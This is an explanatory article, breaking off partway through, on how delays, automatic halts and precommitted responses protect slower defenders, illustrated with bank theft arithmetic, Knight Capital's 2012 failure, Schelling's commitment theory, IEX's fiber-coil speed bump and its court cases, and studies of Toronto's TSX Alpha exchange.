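# Speed bumps, circuit breakers and tripwires as defenses against a faster adversary

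## How a slower defender can hold off a faster attacker

Speed bumps, circuit breakers and tripwires defend against an opponent who acts faster than the defender can respond, without making the defender faster. A speed bump is a required delay before an action takes effect. A circuit breaker automatically stops a process when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. A tripwire is a pre-arranged trigger that commits the defender to a larger response. Stock exchanges, armies, banks and the public libraries from which programmers download code all use at least one of these defenses, and people who supervise AI systems have begun to adopt them.

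An attacker has a speed advantage when they can do harm within the defender's reaction time, which is the time the defender needs to notice an action, decide on a response and carry it out. The attacker need not be fast in any absolute sense. On 17 February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Rome hijacked the plane, told ground control, and flew it to Geneva, where it landed at 6:02 a.m. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, during lunch breaks or at weekends. The hijacker's announcement had made detection easy, as Farhang and Grossklags (2017) point out in *When to Invest in Security?*, but the response took too long.

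The margins are much smaller between computers. Latency is the time a message takes to travel between computer systems plus the time the receiving system takes to act on it. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) describes a billion-dollar arms race among trading firms to reduce it. The same paper documents share-price crashes that ended in less than 650 milliseconds, too quickly for anyone to step in. Even when such events last a few seconds, staff have little chance to intervene, according to *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025). Researchers still disagree about whether trading programs or human traders set them off.

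The usual account of why tempo matters comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who described decision-making as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), the idea grew out of air combat in the Korean War and shaped several generations of US military doctrine. Boyd's briefing slides in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018) advise a fighter to work at a faster rhythm than the adversary or, better, to get inside the adversary's loop, so that the adversary's picture of events never matches what is happening. INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010) treats the popular summary, "the shorter loop always wins", as an over-simplification. Boyd advised both compressing one's own time and stretching out the adversary's, so a defender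 who cannot speed up may still be able to slow the adversary down.

### Delaying the attack

Suppose a thief gets into a bank's payment system and sends out $2 million a minute. The bank needs 30 minutes to notice, decide and shut the system off, so it loses $60 million. Now let the bank hold every outgoing payment for 20 minutes before the money leaves. The payments that the thief enters in the first ten minutes leave between minute 20 and minute 30. At minute 30 the staff close the system, and everything still in the queue stays where it is. The loss falls to $20 million. If r is the rate of harm, T the defender's reaction time and D the delay, then

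harm ≈ r × max(0, T − D).

The formula includes a "max" because harm cannot fall below zero. A 30-minute delay already leaves the thief with nothing, so extending it to 40 minutes only makes honest customers wait ten minutes longer.

In 1999 the computer-security writer Winn Schwartau popularized much the same rule as "time-based security", under which a system is safe if its protection holds for longer than the defender takes to detect an attack and react to it. Schwartau counts detection separately, whereas reaction time as used above includes it. If the protection holds for no time, the system is exposed for the detection time plus the reaction time. A jeweller's window, for example, breaks at one hammer blow, so if the alarm takes a second and the police take two minutes, the robbers have 121 seconds. For a computer network with a very good detection tool, Schwartau calculates an exposure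 of 9 minutes and 10 seconds, of which detection takes only ten seconds. Five of the minutes are for the person on duty to get somewhere they can act, a figure Schwartau admits to choosing so as not to embarrass audiences.

The bank's result assumes that a person or program is watching the queue, because the 30 minutes start when the first fraudulent payment enters it. If the bank learns of the theft only when customers find their money gone, the 30 minutes start at minute 20, and the thief collects the full $60 million a little later than before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says in its guidance on guarding nuclear sites that barriers can slow an intruder at any stage, but only the delay after the first detection helps the guards.

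*UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military manual on electronic security systems, has a worked example that shows how much sensor placement can matter. An intruder climbs a fence, crosses open ground, breaks through an outer door and a hardened inner one, and then needs three minutes inside the room, for a total of 8 minutes and 39 seconds. With a sensor on the fence, the guards have nearly all of that time to respond. If the only working sensor is the motion detector in the room, they have three minutes, even though the doors and walls are the same.

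By this test, the older record of computer break-ins looks bad. Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of breaches up to 2016 and found 150 malware and hacking cases with an exact discovery time. Victims took 198 days on average to notice, though about a third noticed within 60 days. Only five records gave the exact time the thieves took to get the data out, which ranged from two days to two months. Four of those also gave an exact discovery time, and in all four the victim discovered the theft after it had happened. Five records are far too few to establish a general rule, and they are a decade old. Still, a delay of a few hours doesn't help a victim who needs months to notice a break-in.

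A delay also needs an interface that the attacker cannot avoid. An interface here is the channel through which a decision takes effect, such as an exchange's order gateway, a payment system or a software registry. The stock exchange IEX can impose its 350-microsecond delay because orders reach it through a gateway that IEX controls. If the thief at the bank finds a second payment system with no queue, D is zero, whatever the main system's rules.

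### Halting the process automatically

The bank could instead leave payments undelayed and automatically block all of them as soon as suspicious transfers within an hour add up to $5 million. At $2 million a minute, the thief reaches that total in two and a half minutes. If the block takes three seconds to reach the gateway and take effect, another $100,000 gets out, and the loss comes to $5.1 million. The loss is the same whether the staff need 30 minutes or three days to react, because it depends on the much shorter latency of the halt instead. Harm is roughly the threshold plus the theft rate r times that latency. A thief ten times as fast would get away with $6 million.

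Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, had no such rule when its trading system failed in 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers in late July. On the morning of 1 August, customer orders triggered an old function on that server that no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. Over 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short (sold without owning them) another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

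Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were piling up, but the limit was not connected to the system that sent the orders. The firm relied on people watching a screen that gave no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they did not usually read emails of that type. While orders were still going out, staff looking for the cause removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which set off the old fault there too. An automatic stop at the $2 million limit would have triggered at well under a thousandth of Knight's final position.

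An automatic halt works only if it measures the right quantity. Knight's router already had one automatic control, which kept an order's price within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market. But the problem was the number of orders, and the price control did not apply to the 212 orders that set off the disaster because they had arrived before the opening. Stock exchanges that halt trading across a whole market must also choose what to measure.

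Knight's router was also not designed to evade controls, whereas a thief who knows the bank's rule can take $4.9 million an hour without ever tripping it. That is far slower than $2 million a minute, so the rule still helps the bank. But if the staff treat the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong, the thief can continue for a full day and leave with nearly $118 million, about twice what the fast attack would take from a bank with no defenses. An attacker who wants to do damage rather than steal can trip the halt on purpose and lock customers out of their accounts.

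### Committing to a response in advance

A commitment to respond does not change T. The thief can still take $60 million before anybody stops them, but the defender tries to make the theft not worth attempting. If B is the attacker's gain, C is the attacker's loss if the defender responds, and q is the probability of that response, the attack is worthwhile only if B is greater than q × C.

The attacker usually has reason to doubt that the defender will respond, because responding after the harm is done may leave the defender worse off than doing nothing. Ellsberg observed in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture from 1959, that threats are inherently somewhat implausible because the person who makes one would normally prefer not to carry it out. The economist Thomas Schelling had already described a way around this in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956): "the power to constrain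 an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

In Schelling's simplest example, a buyer wants a house that is worth $20,000 to them, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house. The bet is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that penalizes or prevents backing out. It works only if the seller knows about it and cannot get the third party to cancel it.

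For the bank, suppose the thief is a company with $200 million of assets within reach of the courts. A lawsuit would be long and expensive, so the company guesses that the bank would probably not sue, and puts the chance of losing its assets at 25 percent. The expected cost is $50 million and the gain is $60 million, so the theft pays. The bank then signs its claims over to an insurer that sues over every theft, and it publishes the contract. Schelling noticed that car insurers can threaten to sue more convincingly than private drivers can, because an insurer has its reputation in later cases to protect. If the company now puts the chance at 40 percent, the expected cost is $80 million and the theft no longer pays, even though the bank's staff still need their 30 minutes.

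A commitment works only if the attacker believes the defender will respond, so q is the attacker's estimate of that probability, whatever the defender privately intends. A bigger punishment does not always help. Schelling thought a threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe, in which case C rises but q falls. The attacker also does not have to be nearly certain of a response. Schelling's later chapter *The Art of Commitment* argues that the West held back over Hungary in 1956 because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to react, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk.

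The inequality is cruder than it looks. Vick (1983), in *Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, doubts that expected values describe nonfinancial decisions and proposes treating some outcomes as infinitely bad. On that view, even a small q would be enough. The inequality also assumes that the attacker weighs consequences, and no contract with an insurer would have deterred Knight's router. The IAEA warns that the absence of attacks on a site does not show that its defenses deterred anyone, and the same is true of a tripwire that has never been tripped.

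Schelling describes a token force of troops that has no means of escape and is too weak to win, but is certain to draw its country into the fight. Later tripwire garrisons use the same idea. He also describes the plate-glass window of a jewelry store, an example he credits to the journalist Walter Lippmann. Anyone can break the window, but not without creating an uproar. Schwartau gave the same kind of window a protection time of zero. Both are right, because the window can deter a robber without slowing one down.

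The defenses also work better together. With the 20-minute delay in place, the company can steal only $20 million, so any estimate above 10 percent makes the theft a loss. Its original estimate of 25 percent, with an expected cost of $50 million, is more than enough. A delay too short to stop a theft can therefore make a threat effective when the threat alone would be too doubtful. The time lock on a bank vault, another of Schelling's examples, combines the two. It makes a robber wait, and because the clerk can't open the door early, the robber gains nothing by threatening the clerk.

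## IEX and its 350-microsecond delay

The Investors Exchange (IEX), a US stock exchange that opened in 2016, delays every order it receives by 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond. The delay protects people who have posted prices on IEX from faster traders who would otherwise trade at those prices after the market has moved. These traders have the same speed advantage as the thief in the bank example, but their tactic has not been treated as theft. When Citadel Securities, one of the largest of them, challenged IEX before a federal appeals court in Washington, nobody in the case alleged that the tactic was unlawful, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2022).

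### A race for a stale quote

Exchanges depend on market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell a security all day. Suppose a market maker bids $10.00 for 1,000 shares of a company and offers to sell 1,000 at $10.01. If both trades go through, the firm earns a cent a share, or $10. The gap between the two prices, called the bid-ask spread, is market makers' main source of income.

Both prices stay on the exchange's books until somebody trades against them or the market maker changes them. The same shares trade on other exchanges, whose computers sit in several New Jersey data centers. Information takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centers, according to the Eleventh Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026).

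Now suppose the price falls on an exchange 200 microseconds away, and sellers there accept $9.99. The $10.00 bid has become a stale quote, a posted price that no longer matches the market. The market maker and a faster trading firm both have computers next to the exchange where the bid rests, and both learn of the drop at microsecond 200. The fast firm needs 5 microseconds to react and send an order to sell 1,000 shares at $10.00. The market maker needs 15 to react and send a cancellation. The sell order arrives and trades at microsecond 205, before the cancellation arrives at microsecond 215. The fast firm buys the shares back at $9.99 and keeps $10. The market maker loses $10, which is as much as it earns from buying and selling 1,000 shares in a quiet market.

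This practice, called latency arbitrage, requires no secret knowledge. Exchanges process messages one at a time in order of arrival, so one firm comes first even when several see the same public news at the same instant and own the same equipment. The economist Eric Budish and two colleagues made this point in theoretical work in 2015, and argued that the prize for coming first sets off a wasteful race for speed. Market makers who expect to lose the race protect themselves by quoting wider spreads or offering fewer shares, at their customers' expense. Budish later tested this theory on real trading data with Aquilina and O'Neill in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021).

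### Why the coil needs undelayed data

Most of IEX's delay comes from a coil of optical fiber that incoming orders must pass through. The coil was 38 miles long until 2024, when IEX moved its data center and lengthened it to 44 miles to keep the delay the same, according to IEX's *The Speed Bump*.

The coil alone would not protect the market maker. If the $10.00 bid were on IEX, the fast firm's order would enter the coil at microsecond 205 and come out at 555, and the market maker's cancellation would enter at 215 and come out at 565. The fast firm would still win by ten microseconds. In the formula from the bank example, the coil adds 350 microseconds to both the delay D and the defender's reaction time T, so T − D stays the same.

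IEX's advantage comes from letting market data from other exchanges bypass the coil, so its own computer detects the price fall at microsecond 200. Suppose the computer needs 20 microseconds to lower the bid to $9.99. The fast firm's order comes out of the coil 335 microseconds after that, when nobody on IEX is bidding $10.00 any more. The market maker's cancellation is still in the coil, but it no longer matters. The outcome now depends on the reaction time of IEX's computer, which only has to be under 350 microseconds.

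The delay is also slightly longer than the slowest trip between the data centers, which helps when a firm sends orders to every New Jersey exchange at once. A firm may do this when it sees the price of stock-index futures move in Chicago, before any share price in New Jersey has changed. Its orders trade immediately on the other exchanges. News of those trades reaches IEX within 341 microseconds, before the firm's IEX order comes out of the coil at 350.

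The firm could get around this by sending its IEX order 350 microseconds before the others, so that they all arrive together. Investors who split a large order across several exchanges already do this, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, considers it normal practice. But a firm in a race loses by waiting. While it holds back its other orders, its rivals reach the other exchanges first, and IEX receives the resulting price changes. The delay does little harm to a patient investor, and it removes the profit from being first by a few microseconds.

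### Which orders IEX can move

The exemption helps only if IEX may change an order's price without hearing from its owner, as it may with a pegged order. A pegged order's price follows the national best bid and offer, the highest bid and the lowest offer on any US exchange. For example, a buyer might instruct IEX to pay up to the midpoint between the two. When the market moves, IEX recalculates the price from its undelayed data.

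A pegged order adjusts only after a price has changed, but share prices often change in stages, as one exchange after another runs out of buyers at $10.00. IEX therefore uses a published formula, called the Signal or "crumbling quote indicator", to predict when the best bid is about to fall or the best offer is about to rise. When it predicts such a change, the Signal switches on for two milliseconds, or until the price changes. While it is on, a buyer's "discretionary peg" order drops from the midpoint to one cent below the best bid. IEX does not guarantee that the Signal is right, but a false alarm does little harm, since the buyer at worst misses a trade in those two milliseconds.

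None of this helped the market maker in the example, who had displayed a fixed price. For its first several years as an exchange, IEX used the Signal only for certain hidden orders. A displayed bid of $10.00 stayed at $10.00 until its owner's cancellation got through the coil, so a fast trader could pick it off just as easily as on any other exchange. Critics were right that the delay left ordinary displayed orders unprotected. IEX responded in December 2019 by proposing the Discretionary Limit order, or D-Limit, which the SEC approved in 2020. D-Limit orders can be displayed, and they work like ordinary fixed-price orders except that IEX makes their price a cent less aggressive while the Signal is on.

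### How much latency arbitrage costs

Ordinary exchange data does not show these races because it leaves out the losers. When a firm is too late to take or cancel a stale quote, its failed attempt does not change the exchange's order book. Aquilina and colleagues instead used the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include every failed attempt, for the 350 largest companies listed in the United Kingdom over nine weeks in autumn 2015.

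The researchers counted an average of 537 races a day for each of the 100 largest companies, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put it ahead. Races accounted for 22 percent of trading volume in these companies, or 44 percent under the researchers' broadest definition, which allows a race to last up to three milliseconds.

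The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races had lost money one second later. The top three firms won about 55 percent of races, and the top six won 82 percent. The top six also did about 80 percent of the taking in races but had posted only 42 percent of the quotes that were taken, so much of the money went to them from everyone else.

The researchers put the cost of latency arbitrage at 0.0053 percent of the trading that takes place outside races, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. The effective spread, roughly the price of trading immediately, was a little over £3 on the same trade, so eliminating latency arbitrage would make trading about 17 percent cheaper. They estimated the sums at stake in stock markets worldwide at around $5 billion a year.

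The worldwide figure extends one exchange's 2015 data to markets that may work differently. The Eleventh Circuit's judges were less careful when they wrote that investors lose "more than $5 billion each year". The 17 percent figure also depends on a market design that removes latency arbitrage entirely, such as batch auctions, which collect orders and execute them together, whereas IEX can protect only the quotes on its own exchange. Even so, the London records are hard to reconcile with the claim by Bill Harts, a lobbyist for high-frequency traders, that widespread latency arbitrage "is a myth". The cost is 53 pence per £10,000, which helps explain why most investors never notice it.

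### What changed when IEX became an exchange

When IEX became an exchange in 2016, it moved its stocks over in alphabetical order, so for a while only a company's ticker symbol determined whether it traded under the new arrangement. This was close to a natural experiment. Edwin Hu, an economist who worked at the SEC, compared the two groups in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (2018). He found that trading costs fell on average after the switch, and fell further in stocks that had already traded heavily on IEX. Adverse selection, the losses that people who post prices suffer when they trade with better-informed or faster traders, also fell.

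Price discovery, meaning how well prices reflect news, improved on average. But in the stocks with the most IEX trading, each return became more closely related to the one before, which usually means that prices adjust more slowly. Markets Media's *SEC's Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality* (2018) adds that IEX's own contribution to price discovery was small, and that Hu found no change in market quality in 28 stocks where IEX "goes dark".

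Hu's study does not isolate the coil's effect. Each stock that moved over got the delay together with the other effects of IEX's exchange status, including quotes that other venues had to respect. Hu thinks part of the gain may have come from a lower risk of large orders sweeping through the best prices on every exchange at once. The study also predates D-Limit, so it cannot show what the delay does for displayed orders.

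For displayed orders, the main evidence comes from figures that IEX gave the SEC. On an average day, the Signal was on for a given stock for 0.007 percent of trading hours, or about 1.64 seconds. Trades in that time made up 24 percent of IEX's displayed volume, roughly 3,400 times the share expected if trading had been spread evenly over the day. A second set of IEX figures, for early 2020, shows the Signal on for longer, from 0.026 percent of the time in January to 0.125 percent in March, with a similar share of displayed trading. Even in March, the concentration was more than 170 times the even rate.

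### Citadel's first lawsuit

The legal dispute began with the word "immediately." Rule 611 of the SEC's Regulation NMS, the trade-through rule, requires exchanges and other trading venues to have procedures to prevent trades at a worse price than a "protected" quote on another exchange. To qualify for protection, a quote must trade "immediately" when somebody accepts it. When the SEC (2016) took up IEX's application, it recalled that its original 2005 interpretation ruled out any "intentional device" that would delay a response, and IEX's 38-mile coil of fiber is plainly such a device.

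The application drew 474 comments, and before the SEC decided, IEX redesigned how it passed orders on to other exchanges. In June 2016 the SEC approved the application and reinterpreted "immediately" to allow a delay too short to impair fair and efficient access to an exchange's quotes. Markets Media reported that a lawyer for Nasdaq, a rival exchange, had predicted that this reading "would be unlikely to survive judicial scrutiny".

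After the SEC approved D-Limit, Citadel petitioned the D.C. Circuit to overturn the decision, arguing among other things that an intentional delay can never be immediate. The court compared the delay to a girl who blinks once before she obeys an order to clean her room immediately. It denied the petition on 29 July 2022.

Citadel's more serious argument was that the 24 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Large ordinary orders that sweep across several exchanges can themselves make prices crumble, so heavy trading while the Signal is on may be normal business. The court answered that hitting a two-millisecond window takes either extraordinary luck or technology that few firms own, and that investors who sweep several exchanges can time their orders to avoid setting off the Signal. This answer is reasonable, although it does not establish how many of the trades were arbitrage.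 The judges did not need that number, because they had to decide only whether the SEC had substantial evidence and had reasoned sensibly, and courts give the agency wide latitude on technical questions.

Citadel also said that the Signal caught orders it placed on behalf of small investors. The SEC replied that Citadel buys and sells for its own account when it serves those customers, and so controls the timing itself.

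Other market participants objected that the SEC was being inconsistent. Earlier in 2020 it had rejected another exchange's proposal, from Cboe EDGA, for a four-millisecond delay on incoming orders from traders who accept quotes, but not on messages from those who post them. The SEC pointed out that Cboe's delay was about eleven times as long as IEX's, applied to one side only, and let market makers reprice by hand all day, and that Cboe had shown no evidence of latency arbitrage on its exchange. A Toronto exchange has run a one-sided delay like Cboe's.

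### The options exchange

IEX next applied the same design to options, contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price until a set date. US exchanges list about 11,000 stocks but around 1.5 million options, and market makers account for more than 99 percent of the orders and quotes resting in the options markets. When one share price changes, a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of option prices, while an attacker needs only one that is out of date. Five market makers told the SEC that latency arbitrage was a common and costly problem. One spent at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses but did not eliminate them, and another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business.

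IEX's solution is the Options Risk Parameter. IEX's computers take in undelayed quotes from eleven other exchanges and look for options whose best price on those exchanges has moved out of line with the price of the underlying share. When they find one, IEX cancels or reprices the market maker's quote, as the market maker chose in advance, before orders still in the coil can reach it. According to IEX's *Trading Hours and Holidays* page, the tool is optional, and IEX expects market makers to use it for some options but not all.

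The SEC approved the exchange in September 2025, and Citadel, which handles about 30 percent of US stock-option volume, sued again the following month. It could file in the Eleventh Circuit because it is based in Miami. Challengers of federal agencies often regard that court as friendlier than the D.C. Circuit, according to *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The three judges still ruled unanimously against Citadel on 29 May 2026.

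Citadel's main complaint was that the rule favors some traders over others, and in one respect it clearly does. The Options Risk Parameter protects only market makers, and only when a price change is about to hurt them. If a market maker has bid $2.00 for an option that is suddenly worth $2.10, IEX leaves the old bid in place, and a slow investor may sell too cheaply. Citadel called this a "one-sided repricing privilege" that would let market makers back out of trades.

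The court did not dispute the difference in treatment. It replied that an order still in the coil has not matched with any quote, so nobody has backed out of a trade. It also said that the law forbids only unfair discrimination. Market makers have to quote prices continuously across a huge number of options, and the SEC expected investors to get better prices in return for the protection. The exchange had not opened when the court ruled, so that benefit was still a prediction.

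The two sides also disagreed about how to measure the tool's reach. IEX calculated that it would affect quotes for less than 0.001 percent of the trading day on average, and for 0.2 percent, about 47 seconds, in certain options. Citadel wanted to know what share of orders it would affect. The SEC thought this would be misleading, since that share rises as the tool stops more arbitrage orders, but it would also rise if the tool stopped many ordinary orders. Citadel suggested checking against the national audit trail of trades, which collects more than 400 billion records a day. The court found it unrealistic to expect the SEC to do so within the 90 days it had to decide.

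IEX had planned to open the options exchange by the first quarter of 2026 (Markets Media, *IEX Moves Toward Q1 2026 Launch for Options Exchange*), but it opened on 2 October 2026, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house that settles US options trades. IEX scheduled the options for release in six groups through 30 October, so trading data can now begin to show whether the SEC's prediction was right.

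### A small exchange and the trade-through rule

The Eleventh Circuit rejected Citadel's claim that other exchanges could not compete with a venue that has a delay, citing IEX's share of about 3 percent of US stock trading. In the third quarter of 2026, that share was more than 4 percent, and IEX handled about 8.5 percent of trading on exchanges, according to OCC. More than half of all share trading therefore now happens off exchanges, where IEX does not compete. An equal split of exchange trading among the 17 stock exchanges would give each about 6 percent.

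IEX is still small, even though it claims to have fixed a problem affecting a fifth of trading, and the fix itself may be part of the reason. If races make up 22 percent of volume elsewhere, as they did in London, an exchange that prevents them gives up much of that volume. The fastest firms have little reason to post quotes on IEX for protection, because they win the races. IEX has also had to compete on fees, and an SEC filing shows that it introduced a new rebate in March 2026 for members who post displayed orders. These explanations are plausible, but they are not based on measurements.

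IEX's small market share also limits how much the delay can protect the market as a whole. A fast trader who finds no stale quotes to pick off on IEX can look for them on other exchanges, much as the thief could use a second payment system with no queue.

The trade-through rule has helped IEX, because a venue that receives an order cannot ignore a better displayed price on IEX. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) argues that the rule has raised costs and encouraged exchanges to multiply, and that modern technology has made it unnecessary. Brokers would still have to seek the best terms reasonably available for their customers. Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* reports that the SEC estimates venues and brokers would save between $22.8 million and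 $45.6 million a year on maintaining their systems, after a one-time cost of $40.9 million. Citadel has suggested keeping the rule for large exchanges and dropping it for small ones.

Either change would make it easier for brokers who dislike the delay to pass over IEX's quotes. In *A New Era for Equity Market Structure* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects that smaller exchanges could come under more competitive pressure. Full repeal would probably also end the argument over whether 350 microseconds counts as "immediate", at least for stocks, since no quote would need protected status. According to Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026), an SEC official expects the rule to be dropped in the first quarter of 2027.

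Listed options have a separate order-protection plan that the proposal does not change (Morrison Foerster, 2026). An exchange that receives an options order will still have to respect a better price on IEX Options, even if IEX may cancel that price while the order is delayed in the coil.

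## Which speed advantages a delay removes: Toronto, laboratory markets and batch auctions

A delay is symmetric if it applies to everyone's messages, and asymmetric if some people or types of message are exempt. IEX delays every message that a trader sends and exempts only the exchange's own repricing. TSX Alpha, TMX Group's Toronto exchange, exempts market makers. Khapko and Zoican's *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) lists ten delays that exchanges were running or proposing at the time, eight of which slowed traders who wanted to accept a quote but let market makers cancel one without delay.

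### How the exemption works on Alpha

TMX Group relaunched Alpha on 21 September 2015 with a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds on incoming orders. Traders could enter and cancel "post-only" orders without delay if they paid a higher fee and offered a minimum number of shares, at least 500 for large companies. The exchange rejected post-only orders that would trade immediately, so they could only add a quote for somebody else to accept.

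Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 4,000 shares of a stock. Alpha and three other exchanges each show 1,000 shares for sale at $20.00. The fund's broker uses a smart order router, a program that splits a large order and sends a piece to every exchange at once. The three pieces sent to the other exchanges trade immediately. A market maker with a post-only offer on Alpha sees those trades, infers that a large buyer is in the market, and cancels the offer 0.3 milliseconds later, while the fund's fourth order is still waiting. When that order takes effect, between 1 and 3 milliseconds after the others, nobody on Alpha is selling at $20.00, and the fund has to pay $20.01 or more for its last 1,000 shares.

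The broker cannot solve this by sending the Alpha order early. An order sent 2 milliseconds ahead of the rest takes effect anywhere from 1 millisecond before them to 1 millisecond after. An early trade on Alpha warns the market makers on the other three exchanges, and a late order arrives after Alpha's market makers have withdrawn their quotes. With a fixed delay, the broker could time all four orders to take effect together, as investors can on IEX.

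Someone who wants only 200 shares doesn't have this problem. Their broker sends a single order to Alpha, no trade elsewhere reveals it, and the quote is still there when the delay ends. Alpha also began paying brokers 0.10 cents a share for orders that accept a quote, after previously charging them 0.18 cents.

TMX Group (2015) had promised better trades for "natural investors", usually taken to mean people who trade because they want to own or sell the shares. A pension fund is one, yet the exemption lets market makers avoid its orders. Market makers have reason to avoid them because the price often keeps moving after a large purchase. One who sells to the fund at $20.00 may have to buy the shares back at $20.02. The exemption also protects market makers against latency arbitrage, which was TMX's stated aim, but the delay applies equally to a fast firm chasing a stale quote and a fund buying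 a lot of shares.

### Two studies of the same exchange

*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) uses public trading records for 232 large Canadian companies from March 2015 to March 2016, on four exchanges that handled more than 90 percent of Canadian trading. It groups trades in the same direction and less than 30 milliseconds apart into bursts. In bursts that exhausted the best price across the market, about 15 percent of the shares that Alpha showed at that price disappeared without trading before the relaunch, and about two thirds did afterwards. On the other exchanges the figure stayed level or fell.

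On the same day, Alpha also reversed its fees, TMX closed a sister exchange, and brokers no longer had to respect Alpha's quotes under Canada's version of the trade-through rule. To separate the effect of the exemption, Chen and colleagues used the minimum size for post-only orders, since a quote on Alpha at least that large was probably exempt. Nearly all the extra withdrawals occurred when such quotes were present. They also compared Alpha with CX2, an exchange with the same type of fees and no delay. People who posted prices earned about the same on both exchanges when Alpha had no exempt quotes, and about half a cent a share more on Alpha when it did.

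Some of this came at the expense of the other exchanges. Because market makers on Alpha were avoiding large orders, those on the other three exchanges traded against more of them, and their losses to adverse selection rose by 0.2 to 0.3 cents a share. The quoted spread across the market widened by 0.24 cents, from an average of 3.47. The increase occurred only in stocks with higher prices and few shares on offer at each price.

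Market makers on Alpha almost never shared their savings by quoting better prices than anyone else. A market maker who is alone in offering the best price receives the first order, and so gets no warning from trades elsewhere. Alpha matched the best price in the market 36 percent of the time after the relaunch, down from 60 percent.

The other main study, *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018), came from the Bank of Canada and IIROC, the body that then regulated Canadian brokers. It used IIROC's confidential records, which cover every Canadian exchange and identify the trading desk behind each order. The researchers followed 240 companies from July to December 2015, leaving out the month around the relaunch, and matched each with a US company of similar size and share price to control for changes that affected both countries.

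They found no harm to the market as a whole. Effective spreads did not rise relative to those of the US companies, and they found weak evidence that spreads fell by about 0.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent) from an average of 13.5. The average trade grew by about 5 percent, which they attributed to the minimum size for post-only orders. Other exchanges with conventional fees increased their share of small investors' trading from 68.6 to 76.3 percent, whereas Chen and colleagues' account implies that Alpha was drawing those investors away.

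Anderson and colleagues think better data explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues could not see who was trading, and inferred it partly from whether an order went to one exchange or several. That inference fails if brokers change how they send orders, and the institutions that used Alpha most began sending fewer orders to several exchanges at once. This is a good objection to the claim that Alpha drew small investors away from other exchanges, but it applies less to spreads, which can be measured without knowing who traded.

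The figures for small investors are also less reassuring than they look. The other exchanges' share rose partly because TMX had closed one competitor and Alpha had shrunk. Alpha's share of small investors' trading fell from 14.4 to 11.6 percent, but by Chen and colleagues' count its share of all trading fell much further, from nearly 15 percent to 8 or 9 percent by December. Small investors' orders therefore made up a larger share of Alpha's trading than before.

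Averaging may account for some of the remaining gap. The Bank of Canada study's main estimates cover all 240 companies together, while Chen and colleagues found harm in only about half of theirs. The amounts are small. On a $10,000 trade, the effective spread rose by an average of 16 cents in Chen and colleagues' estimates and fell by about 60 cents in Anderson and colleagues'. Whether the delay made the Canadian market worse remains unsettled, but both studies describe the same mechanism, in which market makers on Alpha see trades elsewhere and withdraw before the delayed order arrives.

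### What TMX changed

On 17 July 2023 TMX replaced the random delay with a fixed one of 1 millisecond. TSX (2023) explained that the random delay had kept investors from timing their orders to reach every exchange together, and that the first orders to arrive had signaled market makers to move their quotes before the rest arrived. A broker can now send the Alpha order 1 millisecond before the others so that they all arrive together.

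TSX measured the change with a "hit rate", which compares the volume an order gets when it leaves the delay with the volume available when it entered. The rate rose from 75 to 87 percent for institutions and from 86 to 91 percent for small investors. The 75 percent is compatible with the two thirds of quotes that disappeared in 2015, because the hit rate covers all orders and the earlier figure covers only bursts that exhausted the best price. Market makers lost a little more after each trade than under the random delay, as expected if they could avoid fewer large orders. These figures come from TSX, which made the change, and cover only the first weeks after it.

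The minimum size for post-only orders also fell on 3 November 2025, to one board lot, the standard trading unit, which is usually 100 shares (TMX Group's *TSX Alpha Exchange Receives Regulatory Approval Regarding Amendments to the Post Only* (2025)). Anderson and colleagues attributed larger trades to the old minimum, so their most favorable finding may not describe Alpha today.

### Buying speed in a laboratory

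Firms do not publish what they spend on speed, so trading records cannot show whether delays reduce that spending. Khapko and Zoican tested this in 2019 with 56 undergraduates at the University of Toronto, mostly in groups of three. In each of 32 rounds, a stale quote worth 100 coins appeared, and a computer playing the market maker tried to cancel it. The first student whose order arrived before the cancellation took all 100 coins. If the computer was first, nobody earned anything.

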